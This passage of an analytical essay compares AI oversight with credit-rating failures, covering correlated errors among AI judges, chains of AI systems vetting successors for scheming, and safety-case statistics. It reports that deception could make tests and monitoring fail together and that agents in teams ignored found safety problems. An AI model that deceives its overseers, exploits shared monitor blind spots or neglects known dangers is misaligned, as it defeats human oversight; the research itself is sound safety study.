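Two accurate models will often agree even if their errors are independent. If each is right 90 percent of the time, both are right 81 percent of the time. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. It is 0 for models that agree no more than expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. They compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers.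 More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

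Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some of this agreement may occur only because certain wrong options are tempting.

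Their regression also estimates how much more often two models agree when they share a developer. On Helm, a shared developer added 2.2 percentage points to the agreement rate, compared with 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6, both more than the 5.0 points for the same gain in accuracy.

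Later researchers converted such correlations into an effective number of judges. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their judgments reduces random variation only as much as averaging those of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges would. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, no matter how many judges are added.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, almost the same as the best single judge, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with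 about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to four to six independent judges on such tasks. That comparison favors people, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. A bias shared by most people would have been included in the key, so it could not have counted as an error.

The effective number describes an average and can miss the case in which every model fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems (5.2 percent), so no vote among the models could have produced a right answer to those. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted that all would fail on 2.3 percent. Because 17 is a small count, the 95 percent interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1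 percent. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a joint failure.

Chen's results on science questions suggest that multiple-choice tests hide joint failures, because models can guess the right option. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions, at least one model was right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on the same ten. Most work that needs oversight is open-ended, so the multiple-choice results may understate how often models fail together.

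More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21 on a larger set of pairs and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

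Nobody has established why stronger models' errors are more alike. *Three Ceilings* (2026) assumes that progress removes errors specific to one model faster than errors all models share, which would leave mostly shared errors, much as pooling bonds leaves mostly shared risk. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the similarity. If 3 percent of the labels were wrong, otherwise independent judges with a measured error rate of 8 percent would show a correlation of about 0.3, which is substantial but well below 0.56.

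The correlations also vary with the task, so a figure measured on one kind of work is a poor guide to another. Kohli found that Claude and Gemini had the most correlated errors of any pair, at 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 for Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while several other leading models averaged 0.90 with one another.

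### Do judges from different developers help?

Choosing judges from different developers reduces correlated errors less than one might expect. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each model family, the panel's effective number of independent judges fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) helps to explain why. It measures how often two models both accept the same false claim, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activations. The formula for the two-bond pool also applies to these joint errors, with accepted false claims in place of defaults. Across 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, then by the formula joint errors should fall only from 9.8 to 8.2 percent.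 Measured joint errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a second type of classifier they rose slightly.

Mixing strong and weak judges is more effective at making their errors independent, but the weak judges also make more mistakes. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on RewardBench, a general benchmark, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related choices.

| Panel | RewardBench: effective judges | Majority right | PKU-SafeRLHF: effective judges | Majority right |
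|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Six leading and five open-weight models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, the three strong judges were more accurate than the more diverse panel of eleven, even though they were equivalent to far fewer independent judges. On the safety-related choices, where the strong judges had a much smaller advantage, the diverse panel did best. A developer therefore needs to know both how accurate the judges are and how their errors are related on the kind of work they will judge.

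Detecting an error that all the judges share requires some outside source of truth. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal such an error. Each score is the true quality of the work plus the judge's error. If the true quality were one point lower and every judge's error one point higher, the scores would be the same, and so would the disagreement among the judges, so neither can reveal the shared error.

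A logical check can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to two models separately, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the check could prove only 2 to 11 percent false. It misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

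### Evidence networks and decisive tests

For safety studies, Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which claims depend on which and how strongly. In the ten-study example, an analyst would add the shared assumption as a separate item, give it a 5 percent chance of being false and connect it to all ten studies. The network would then correctly give about 5 percent instead of one in ten million, but only if the analyst had thought of the assumption.

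The other inputs are also matters of judgement. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a method in which the user decides at every step whether the conclusion needs all of its supporting claims or only some. The user also sets a weight for each link and an allowance for doubts that the listed claims do not cover.

Wrongly assuming that claims are independent can make an argument look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on whether the argument needs all of them to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines methods that treat claims as independent and require all of them to hold. Under these methods, adding an uncertain claim always lowers confidence, so a more thorough argument can look weaker. Ten independent claims that are each 95 percent likely have only a 60 percent chance of all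 being true, but that chance is 95 percent if the claims are either all true or all false. Correlation therefore strengthens such an argument, as it helps the junior tranche in the two-bond pool, but it weakens an argument that relies on any one of ten separate studies to reveal a danger.

Relying on fewer, more decisive tests makes the correlations easier to handle. One more study with the same 20 percent error rate would cut the 5 percent risk in the example to about 1 percent if it was independent of the other ten and did not rely on their assumption. A thousand more studies that relied on that assumption would leave the risk at 5 percent. But somebody has to decide which studies are decisive, and if an AI agent does, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement.

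Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative studies. Developers would score the new studies on how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. This would give reviewers less to read, but it would not remove an error common to the original research, because studies that reproduced the error would score better than studies that corrected it.

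### No agreed model of correlation

S&P assumed too low a correlation for subprime bonds, but the assumption was explicit, and a critic could recalculate a tranche's rating with a higher correlation. By contrast, nobody has an agreed model of how the errors in safety findings are related. Statistical work on AI judges is further along but also relies on strong assumptions. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) assumes that a single factor accounts for the judges' common error, much as Vasicek did for borrowers, and calls this assumption "load-bearing and untestable".

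For now, an unstated assumption is more dangerous than a wrong parameter. Someone who treats ten favourable studies as ten separate reasons for confidence has assumed that they are independent, probably without noticing. Developers can at least write down what their evidence has in common. In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible" and stated its belief that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. If that belief were wrong, behavioural tests, audits and monitoring could all mislead together, so critics can usefully ask how likely it is to be wrong.

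## Ratings built on other ratings, and AI systems that oversee AI systems

When agencies rated an ABS CDO, they started from the existing ratings of the mortgage bonds in its pool. Several plans for overseeing advanced AI similarly rely on one AI system to help people judge the next. Their safety depends on what happens when an early judgment is wrong.

### Two groups in one agency

MacKenzie reconstructed the agencies' procedures from documents and 87 interviews, 29 of them from before the crisis. Most of the people he interviewed at the agencies were CDO specialists, so he reports less about those who rated mortgage bonds.

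At Moody's, S&P and Fitch, one group rated asset-backed securities (ABSs) and another rated CDOs. The ABS group considered how a pool of mortgages would perform in a severe slump. For a AAA rating, S&P used default rates from the Great Depression. If 10 percent of ordinary mortgages would default in such a slump, 40 percent of a risky subprime pool might default, and a AAA tranche had to withstand those defaults. The group had no explicit number for correlation, because the slump scenario already allowed for many borrowers defaulting together.

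The CDO group had developed its methods on corporate debt, taking the default probabilities for its Gaussian copula software from the corporate bond department's ratings. For an ABS CDO, it used the ABS group's ratings in the same way and treated the mortgage bonds much like corporate bonds, which saved a great deal of work.

But pooling removes only the risk that is specific to one security, and a mortgage bond has much less of that than a company bond. A mortgage bond is already backed by thousands of loans from all over the country, so most of its remaining risk comes from things that affect all the loans, such as a national fall in house prices. MacKenzie describes the agencies as counting the benefit of diversification twice. Neither group had to break its own rules to do this.

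He also considers what would have happened if the ABS group had rated the whole structure by merging all the mortgages and applying its AAA slump to them. Most of the BBB bonds would probably have stopped paying, and the CDO could not have had large AAA tranches. He found no case of an agency doing this, and his interviewees thought it would have taken too much computing.

### From 0.3 to 0.8

The CDO group therefore accounted for shared risk only through the correlation it entered. S&P used a correlation of 0.3 between two subprime bonds. Moody's started from 0.22 and added 0.1 if the bonds dated from about the same time. Fitch seems to have used 0.55, but its software simulated one year at a time, and the results may have been no stricter than S&P's. Fitch also became less important over time, and by 2006 and 2007 it rated only about 15 percent of CDOs, while S&P and Moody's each rated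 85 to 95 percent.

In 2001, a correlation assumption of 0.3 could seem cautious. One estimate, based on losses between 1995 and 2002, put the average correlation between pools of American mortgages at 0.06. Subprime bonds also made up only 30 to 40 percent of a typical ABS CDO, so the correlations between different kinds of security mattered as much to the rating. By 2004 the subprime share was commonly three quarters or more, so the rating depended far more on the 0.3 assumption.

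One interviewee said that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB mortgage bonds unprofitable. The earlier rough calculation for a tranche with a 25 percent cushion supports this. At that correlation, the chance that losses reach the tranche within five years is about 0.17 percent, which is just too high for a AAA rating.

Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency tried an analysis that goes back to the original loans, known in the market as a drilldown. They simulated mortgage defaults with Vasicek's model, passed the losses on to the BBB bonds, and recorded how often the bonds defaulted together. The correlation between the bonds was about 0.8. At that level, the rough calculation gives the tranche a 1 percent chance of losses, ten times the limit for AAA. But rating ABS CDOs was not the specialists' job at the time, they knew that their method was simple, and they never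 wrote up the analysis.

The same agencies did use drilldowns for CDO-squareds built from corporate CDOs. The CDO group was responsible for both layers of these deals. It merged the underlying pools and ran its model on the companies themselves, which also revealed when one company's debt appeared in several pools. This made the deals less profitable to create, so the market for them stayed small. MacKenzie takes the contrast as evidence that the division of work, and not only the agencies' desire for fees, affected the ratings. This is good evidence, but the comparison is imperfect. A corporate CDO-squared may involve hundreds of companies, whereas an ABS CDO can rest on hundreds of thousands of mortgages, so the cost of a drilldown could explain part of the difference.

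People outside the agencies who understood one layer could also misjudge the other. A trading group at Morgan Stanley expected many subprime bonds to fail, so it bought $2 billion of insurance on BBB ones. To cover the premiums, it sold insurance on $16 billion or more of AAA tranches from ABS CDOs, whose pools consisted largely of the same kind of BBB bond. The group was right about the bonds but lost $9 billion. MacKenzie argues that a trader in corporate CDOs would have seen immediately that the position depended on low correlation.

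### The investors who used to check

Banks could make a lot of money from the difference between the two groups' methods. A bank could buy BBB bonds, which paid relatively high interest, and finance most of the purchase by issuing AAA debt, which paid less. The bank kept most of the difference in interest. Only eight of the 283 CDOs issued from 1997 to 1999 were ABS CDOs. Issuance passed $20 billion in 2001 and reached $307.7 billion in 2006.

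This demand displaced some of the market's most careful investors. BBB mortgage bonds had been hard to sell, and many deals could not go ahead without buyers for them, so issuers often tried to sell them first. The buyers tended to be specialists, some with their own models of mortgage default. They could ask for data on every loan, and as late as 2001 to 2003 they might have a week to study it. If they found too many risky loans, they could insist that the issuer change the pool. Buyers of the AAA tranches, whom one interviewee called "people who don't want to think", benefited from this scrutiny without having to do it themselves.

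By 2005 and 2006, CDOs had almost entirely replaced these investors, and buyers often had less than a day for analysis instead of a week. Some CDO managers still tried to be selective. One avoided bonds from the subprime lender Ameriquest, and another had built tools that did much of the analysis in an hour or two. But a manager who had agreed to create a CDO had to fill it to earn the fee. Since CDOs wanted more BBB bonds than existed, even issuers with poor reputations could sell theirs.

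MacKenzie considers it plausible, but not proven, that losing these investors led to looser mortgage lending. Unemployment and falling house prices also drove up defaults, and CDOs were one of several sources of demand for the safer mortgage bonds.

### Splitting up a task for AI systems

In 2018, AI researchers published two influential proposals for supervising work that is too difficult for a person to judge directly. One, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei), described iterated amplification. Suppose a person has to decide which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The person asks an AI system a series of smaller questions, such as what each design would cost, and uses the answers to decide. The AI system then learns to predict the person's final answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for harder questions,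 and the process repeats. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person chooses questions and combines the answers.

The person judges the smaller answers while combining them, and nobody grades them separately. There is no outside measure of a good final answer. The main assumption is that a person working with several copies of the system can do better than one copy alone; even a small improvement is enough to train on.

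Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network. A fixed program stood in for the person, so the tests could not show whether people can usefully split up real problems. The AI system learned the tasks almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of difficulty, because a harder question requires correct answers to several easier ones.

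The program had some protection against bad answers because it could look up basic facts directly, such as whether two points in the network were connected, and it returned a question mark when the smaller answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. But the trained system answers in a single step and keeps no record of smaller answers, so someone who doubts the result has to split up the question again.

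Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed splitting up the evaluation instead. In reward modelling, a model learns from a user's feedback to score an AI agent's work, and the agent trains to earn high scores. In the recursive version, agents trained on narrower tasks help the user evaluate an agent with a broader task. If that agent writes novels, its helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. The user then uses their reports to give feedback on the novel.

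This assumes that a model can learn what the user wants, that judging work is easier than producing it, and that each helper has a simpler task than the agent under evaluation. Together, the helpers must also check everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the novel copies another book, training may reward plagiarism. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for omissions.

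They left open whether mistakes grow from one level to the next. If developers could keep the mistakes within limits, an argument like mathematical induction might apply, with each well-behaved agent helping to produce another. In both proposals a person still gives the feedback or combines the answers, at least at first. But as levels are added, that person does less of the evaluation and the result depends more on AI assistance.

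### A chain of ten

The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine extends this to generations of AI systems. Agent 0 helps to gather evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. Supporters hope that if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor will be able to do the research needed to make it safe. If Agent 1 will also do safety research, the assessment of Agent 1 has to cover whether people can evaluate that research well enough to judge Agent 2. Mistakes can also be passed on, as when an agent invents a flawed measure of safety and the flaw affects all later research that tries to improve on that measure.

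If the chain has ten links and each independently has a 95 percent chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, as it was for ten independent claims in a safety argument. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require each link to be about 99.5 percent reliable.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that oversight generally succeeds less often as the overseen system's capability advantage grows. A developer might therefore make the capability gap at each link smaller, but the chain would then need more links. Replacing ten links with twenty helps only if the failure rate per link falls by more than about half. If each link is 98 percent reliable, all twenty are sound 67 percent of the time, but at 97 percent this drops to 54 percent.

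Checks between the levels can do much more. If a reviewer catches 80 percent of failures and the developer repairs all of those, undetected failures fall from 5 percent to 1 percent per link, and the whole chain is sound about 90 percent of the time. A second reviewer who catches 80 percent of what the first one missed raises this to 98 percent. If the second reviewer misses the same failures as the first, the figure stays at 90 percent.

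*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that checking can work well under good conditions. The task was a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and more than a million moves. Even with an average of one error per million moves, the chance of a perfect run would be only about 35 percent. The system collected at least three answers for each move, discarded suspicious ones and chose among the rest by vote, and it finished without an error. But a few moves needed many more votes than the others, which the researchers treated as a possible sign of correlated errors. Each move in the puzzle also has a definite correct answer, and extra votes do not correct a mistake that all the answers share.

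It also matters whether a late correction is good enough. Suppose the reviewers catch nothing at first, but each link has a 50 percent chance of correcting a fault it inherits. The tenth link is then sound about 91 percent of the time, but the chance that no link failed is still 60 percent. A sound final result may be all that matters for a summary or a plan, but it is not enough if an earlier link was an AI system that did serious damage or sabotaged the work on its successor.

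### Who can reopen a verdict?

Splitting up a task is much safer when someone is responsible for the whole and can reopen the judgment on any part, going back to the original evidence if necessary. Nobody at the rating agencies had this role for ABS CDOs. The specialists who ran the drilldown had reopened the ratings of the underlying securities but were not responsible for the CDO's rating, and the people who were responsible for it took the underlying ratings as given. For corporate CDO-squareds, the same group reopened the underlying ratings and was responsible for the final one.

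Goldman Sachs may be another example. Around 2006 it began to model ABS CDOs from the underlying securities up, which gave significantly more pessimistic results than the standard method. It sold or hedged its positions months before the crisis. Several interviewees described the bank as less rigidly divided than its competitors, but MacKenzie could not establish whether the new model influenced the decision to sell.

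*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from an experiment in which AI agents were asked to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible on the data provided. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams where a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Claude Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower, but with two less capable models the difference was only about 1 and 5 points.

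Much of the difference came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for dangerous mistakes, and when they found a problem they more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's. Reviewing each other's parts did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

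This was a choice between two stated goals, because catching more cases meant spending more. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether agents act on a visible danger than of whether they can find a hidden one. The gap also varied by task, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on another task. Still, the failed reviews are a warning to developers who plan to add more AI reviewers without giving any of them authority over the result.

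A person can be responsible for an overall judgment without being able to recheck the judgments it rests on. In the early stages of the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people choose the research directions and put together the safety assessment. Later, AI agents increasingly do this work, and people act more like a funding body that judges the results of a grant. They still decide whether to approve the next system, but they may no longer be able to redo the work behind the recommendation. Splitting the work into smaller pieces helps only if people can judge the pieces more easily than the whole, and experts may still disagree about some pieces, such as how much one experiment reveals about a different AI system.

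A developer could preserve some of this ability by picking a few lower-level findings at random and having a separate team rebuild them from the raw data before approving the next generation. That team would need the authority to delay approval and members who can still follow the work.

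## What past data can and cannot certify

Going back to the raw data helps only if the data cover the conditions that matter. The specialists who ran the drilldown in 2006 started from individual mortgages, but they still needed an estimate of how likely each one was to default. Agencies based such estimates on the repayment records of earlier loans, and most of those records came from years when house prices rose.

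### Millions of loans, one housing market

Frank Raiter, the former head of S&P's residential mortgage group, testified to a Senate panel that S&P had no data of its own on how individual loans performed (*Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, 2010). Its customers supplied records of about 250,000 loans for the model S&P introduced in 1996. The model estimated each loan's probability of default from its characteristics, including the borrower's FICO credit score. The next version, from late 2002 or early 2003, used about 650,000 loans.

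S&P's analysts then collected data on 2.8 million loans. By early 2004, their preliminary results suggested that the existing model underestimated the risk of some subprime loans and some Alt-A loans, a category between prime and subprime. S&P postponed the new model because it lacked staff and computing support, and to Raiter's knowledge never used it. Raiter believes that using the new model would have made deals containing the worst loans uneconomic.

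The larger data set probably would have helped S&P tell riskier loans from safer ones. It could help much less with predicting a national slump, because loans made in the same years go through the same economy. In Vasicek's model, a million loans from one period are enough to estimate that period's default rate almost exactly, but they provide only one observation of the shared factor *Y*. Even with ten independent observations of *Y*, a generous assumption for ten years of mortgage data, there is a 79 percent chance that none is as bad as two standard deviations below average. At that level, loans with a 5 percent default probability default at a rate of 20 percent.

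Rising prices also made risky borrowers look safer than they were. A homeowner who cannot keep up the payments can sell the house or take out a new loan against its higher value, and either way the old loan is paid off. Roger Stein, who led the modelling group at Moody's, told FCIC staff that a loan repaid early can no longer default, so in a period of heavy early repayment "even very risky borrowers leave the pool early". The records therefore contained many borrowers who avoided default only because prices were rising.

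To forecast defaults in a slump, an analyst needs to know how far house prices will fall and how strongly defaults respond to a given fall. Regional slumps offered some evidence about the response but little about the chance of a nationwide fall. Jay Siegel, who had helped develop a Moody's mortgage model, told the FCIC that the statistics might have covered parts of the fall at state level, but that the national fall was "more stressful than the statistics call for". House prices rose on average across the scenarios in that model, and it put little weight on a sharp nationwide fall.

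### Expert judgment inside a statistical model

Moody's modellers knew that their data were inadequate. Stein said that historical data alone are enough for a model only if they are plentiful and cover several economic cycles, the model describes the problem completely, and the world will not change materially. He did not think anyone at Moody's believed any of these conditions held for subprime mortgages.

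Moody's introduced its subprime model only after the housing market had peaked, and it adjusted the parameters until the predicted losses matched the views of its mortgage analysts. The model ran each pool of loans through 1,250 economic scenarios. Moody's multiplied the single worst result by a factor of more than two and used that figure as the starting point for the cushion that a Aaa bond needed. The modellers chose the factor so that the final losses on a set of representative pools matched what the analysts considered severe enough. Stein said that historical data "provided no guidance in this regard".

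An FCIC interviewer asked why Moody's needed a model at all if the analysts' opinions determined the answer. Stein replied that the data were informative about the shape of relationships, such as how early repayment varies with the type of loan, even if they implied losses that were too low. The model also let Moody's rank deals consistently and explain its ratings. These are good reasons to have a model, and the adjustments made the ratings stricter than the data alone would have. But the size of the Aaa cushion depended on a judgment about events that nobody had observed, and running more scenarios could not add evidence for that judgment.

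Stein's group later added the crisis to the data and found that historical data alone still produced smaller losses in the extreme scenarios than the analysts thought appropriate.

### How selling loans changed them

A model can also fail because the people it describes change their behaviour. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) applies it to subprime lending between 1997 and 2006.

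The argument depends on the difference between hard information, which a lender can document, such as a credit score, and soft information, which it cannot, such as a loan officer's impression that the applicant may soon lose a job. A lender that plans to keep a loan has a reason to interview the applicant. A lender that plans to sell the loan earns nothing from the interview, because the buyer sees only the hard information and bases the price on it. As lenders sell more loans, they stop collecting soft information and start lending to borrowers whom an interview would have ruled out. Two borrowers with the same credit score, one from 1998 and one from 2005, may therefore carry quite different risks.

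Rajan, Seru and Vig's 2009 draft of *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* reports that investors bought about 30 percent of new subprime loans through securitisation in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006. Over the same period, the share of the variation in interest rates that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios could explain rose from about 3 percent to almost 50 percent. One would expect this if lenders had stopped using other information.

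Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans made between 1997 and 2000 and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted, which was 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. The errors were larger for loans made in 2005 and 2006. The table shows how far the average prediction was too low, in percentage points, and how much two changes to the model reduced the error.

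| Loans made in | Model fitted on 1997–2000 | Model refitted on all earlier years | Refitted, and given the later change in house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

No analyst could have used the model in the last column, because it includes each state's actual price changes over the following two years. Even with that information, about half of the refitted model's error remained. The fall in prices cannot be the whole explanation, because the model had also underpredicted defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, when national house prices were no lower two years later. From 2003 on, errors were larger for loans with little documentation of income or assets, where an interview would have mattered most.

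Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models that Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitisation is the main reason. They studied loans made between 2004 and 2016. Both their traditional and machine-learning models also became inaccurate on loans made after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. They suggest that the link between what a lender knows when it makes a loan and what later happens to the borrower's finances and house value is itself unstable. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made the traditional model more stable but did little for the machine-learning one.

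Selling loans may still have made lenders careless before 2007, and the pattern in the low-documentation loans is hard to explain otherwise. But these findings suggest that better incentives for lenders would not have been enough to make the models reliable.

### How much an evaluator would have to know

In *When AAA Satisfies Nothing*, Pollanen (2026) asks whether anyone could have justified a AAA rating on these securities with the information available. The argument uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, and applies to any evaluator that approves or rejects candidates.

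Call a candidate sound if it will do what the approval promises. Let *p* be the share of all candidates that are sound, *S* the share of sound candidates that the evaluator approves, and *F* the share of unsound candidates that it approves. The probability that an approved candidate is sound is then

*pS* / (*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

For this probability to be at least *t*, the evaluator must approve sound candidates more often than unsound ones by a factor of at least

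*S*/*F* = [*t*/(1 − *t*)] × [(1 − *p*)/*p*]

Suppose an evaluator reviews 10,000 sound securities and 10,000 unsound ones, and 99.99 percent of its approvals must be right. If it approves all the sound securities, it can approve only one unsound one. It must therefore be about 10,000 times as likely to approve a sound security as an unsound one. This ratio falls quickly as the share of sound securities rises.

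| Share of candidates that are sound | Required *S*/*F* for 99.9% reliability | For 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 101 |
| 90% | 111 | 1,111 |
| 50% | 999 | 9,999 |
| 30% | 2,331 | 23,331 |
| 10% | 8,991 | 89,991 |

The available evidence limits how high *S*/*F* can go. If no pattern in the evidence is more than 100 times as common among sound candidates as among unsound ones, no method of analysing that evidence can achieve a ratio above 100. At a ratio of 100, if half the candidates are sound, about 99 percent of those approved will be sound. Using 100 as a benchmark, Pollanen concludes that the AAA claim required about 100 times as much discriminating power as the evidence provided, or 10 times as much if AAA meant 99.9 percent.

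### Testing the bound

The formula is correct, but the conclusion about CDOs depends on its inputs, most importantly the share of sound candidates. Pollanen calls 50 percent generous because most of the securities were later downgraded. But an analyst in 2005 did not know that, and a different share changes the result greatly. If 99 percent of candidates are sound, a ratio of 101 is enough, and the benchmark almost provides it.

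Using a single share also hides how these securities failed. Most would survive if house prices kept rising and most would fail together if prices collapsed, so *p* was close to 1 in one case and close to 0 in the other. The agencies mainly had to judge how likely a collapse was, and being better at telling one CDO from another would not have helped much. This weakens their position in one respect, because they needed grounds for believing that *p* was about 99 percent, and records from a boom could not provide them.

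Pollanen also counts a security as unsound if it was downgraded to below investment grade within five years, even if it never missed a payment. This matters a lot for AAA mortgage bonds, because many were downgraded while their average loss of principal was only 2.3 percent. It matters much less for ABS CDOs, whose AAA tranches lost most of their principal. This definition also accounts for the paper's finding that the ratings fell short by a factor of about 90,000. The factor compares the odds of survival implied by the ratings, 9,999 to 1, with odds of 1 to 9 in roughly the worst part of the market. It measures how badly those ratings turned out but cannot show that a better rating was impossible.

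The benchmark of 100 is also an assumption. Published credit models typically have an AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random sound loan above a random unsound one) between 0.80 and 0.90. If the scores of sound and unsound candidates follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.90 gives a ratio of 101 when the evaluator approves 1 in 1,000 unsound candidates and 283 when it approves 1 in 10,000. The ratio keeps rising as the evaluator becomes stricter, so 100 is not a ceiling under these assumptions.

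In practice, the need to approve a reasonable number of candidates limits the ratio. If half the candidates are sound and the AUC is 0.90, the same bell curves give a ratio of about 100 when the evaluator approves 5 percent of all candidates and about 50 when it approves 10 percent. An agency that gave AAA ratings to most of the senior tranches it saw would have had an even lower ratio. The benchmark therefore seems fair for an evaluator working at scale, though a very selective one could do better.

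Issuers could also have changed the problem by making the cushion thicker. In the earlier example of a large pool, with a 5 percent chance of default per loan and an asset correlation of 0.20, losses reach a tranche with a 12 percent cushion 1.2 percent of the time. With a 25 percent cushion, they reach it about 0.01 percent of the time, and only about 0.2 percent even if the true default probability is 10 percent. If lenders always recover half of a defaulted loan, a 50 percent cushion protects the tranche even if every borrower defaults, so nobody needs to predict defaults. Pollanen accepts that more subordination can raise the limit, and applies the result only to CDOs as banks built them.

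The paper's modern example, collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), is less convincing. CLOs are pools of company loans divided into tranches, and no AAA tranche has ever defaulted through a loss of principal. Pollanen assumes that only about 40 percent of candidates are sound, which is hard to reconcile with that record. He is right, however, that the record does not settle whether the tranches are sound. For a time in 2009, the loans behind AAA tranches were worth only 85 percent of what the tranches were owed. In June 2020, AAA tranches in 12.5 percent of reporting CLOs failed S&P's model test for the grade, and the agencies relied on other considerations rather than downgrade them. About 90 percent of such loans now lack the covenants that let lenders step in early, compared with about 20 percent in 2007.

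Pollanen proposes that a rating should include its assumptions. A report might give a 99.99 percent chance of survival if correlations stay at their historical average, 92 percent under moderate stress and 65 percent under severe stress. These figures are only illustrative, but they would show a buyer which assumption to question.

### No failures in *n* tests

When an AI system has never failed, the people testing it face the same problem as investors in CLOs. If a system fails on a share *f* of its tasks, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when *f* is approximately 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

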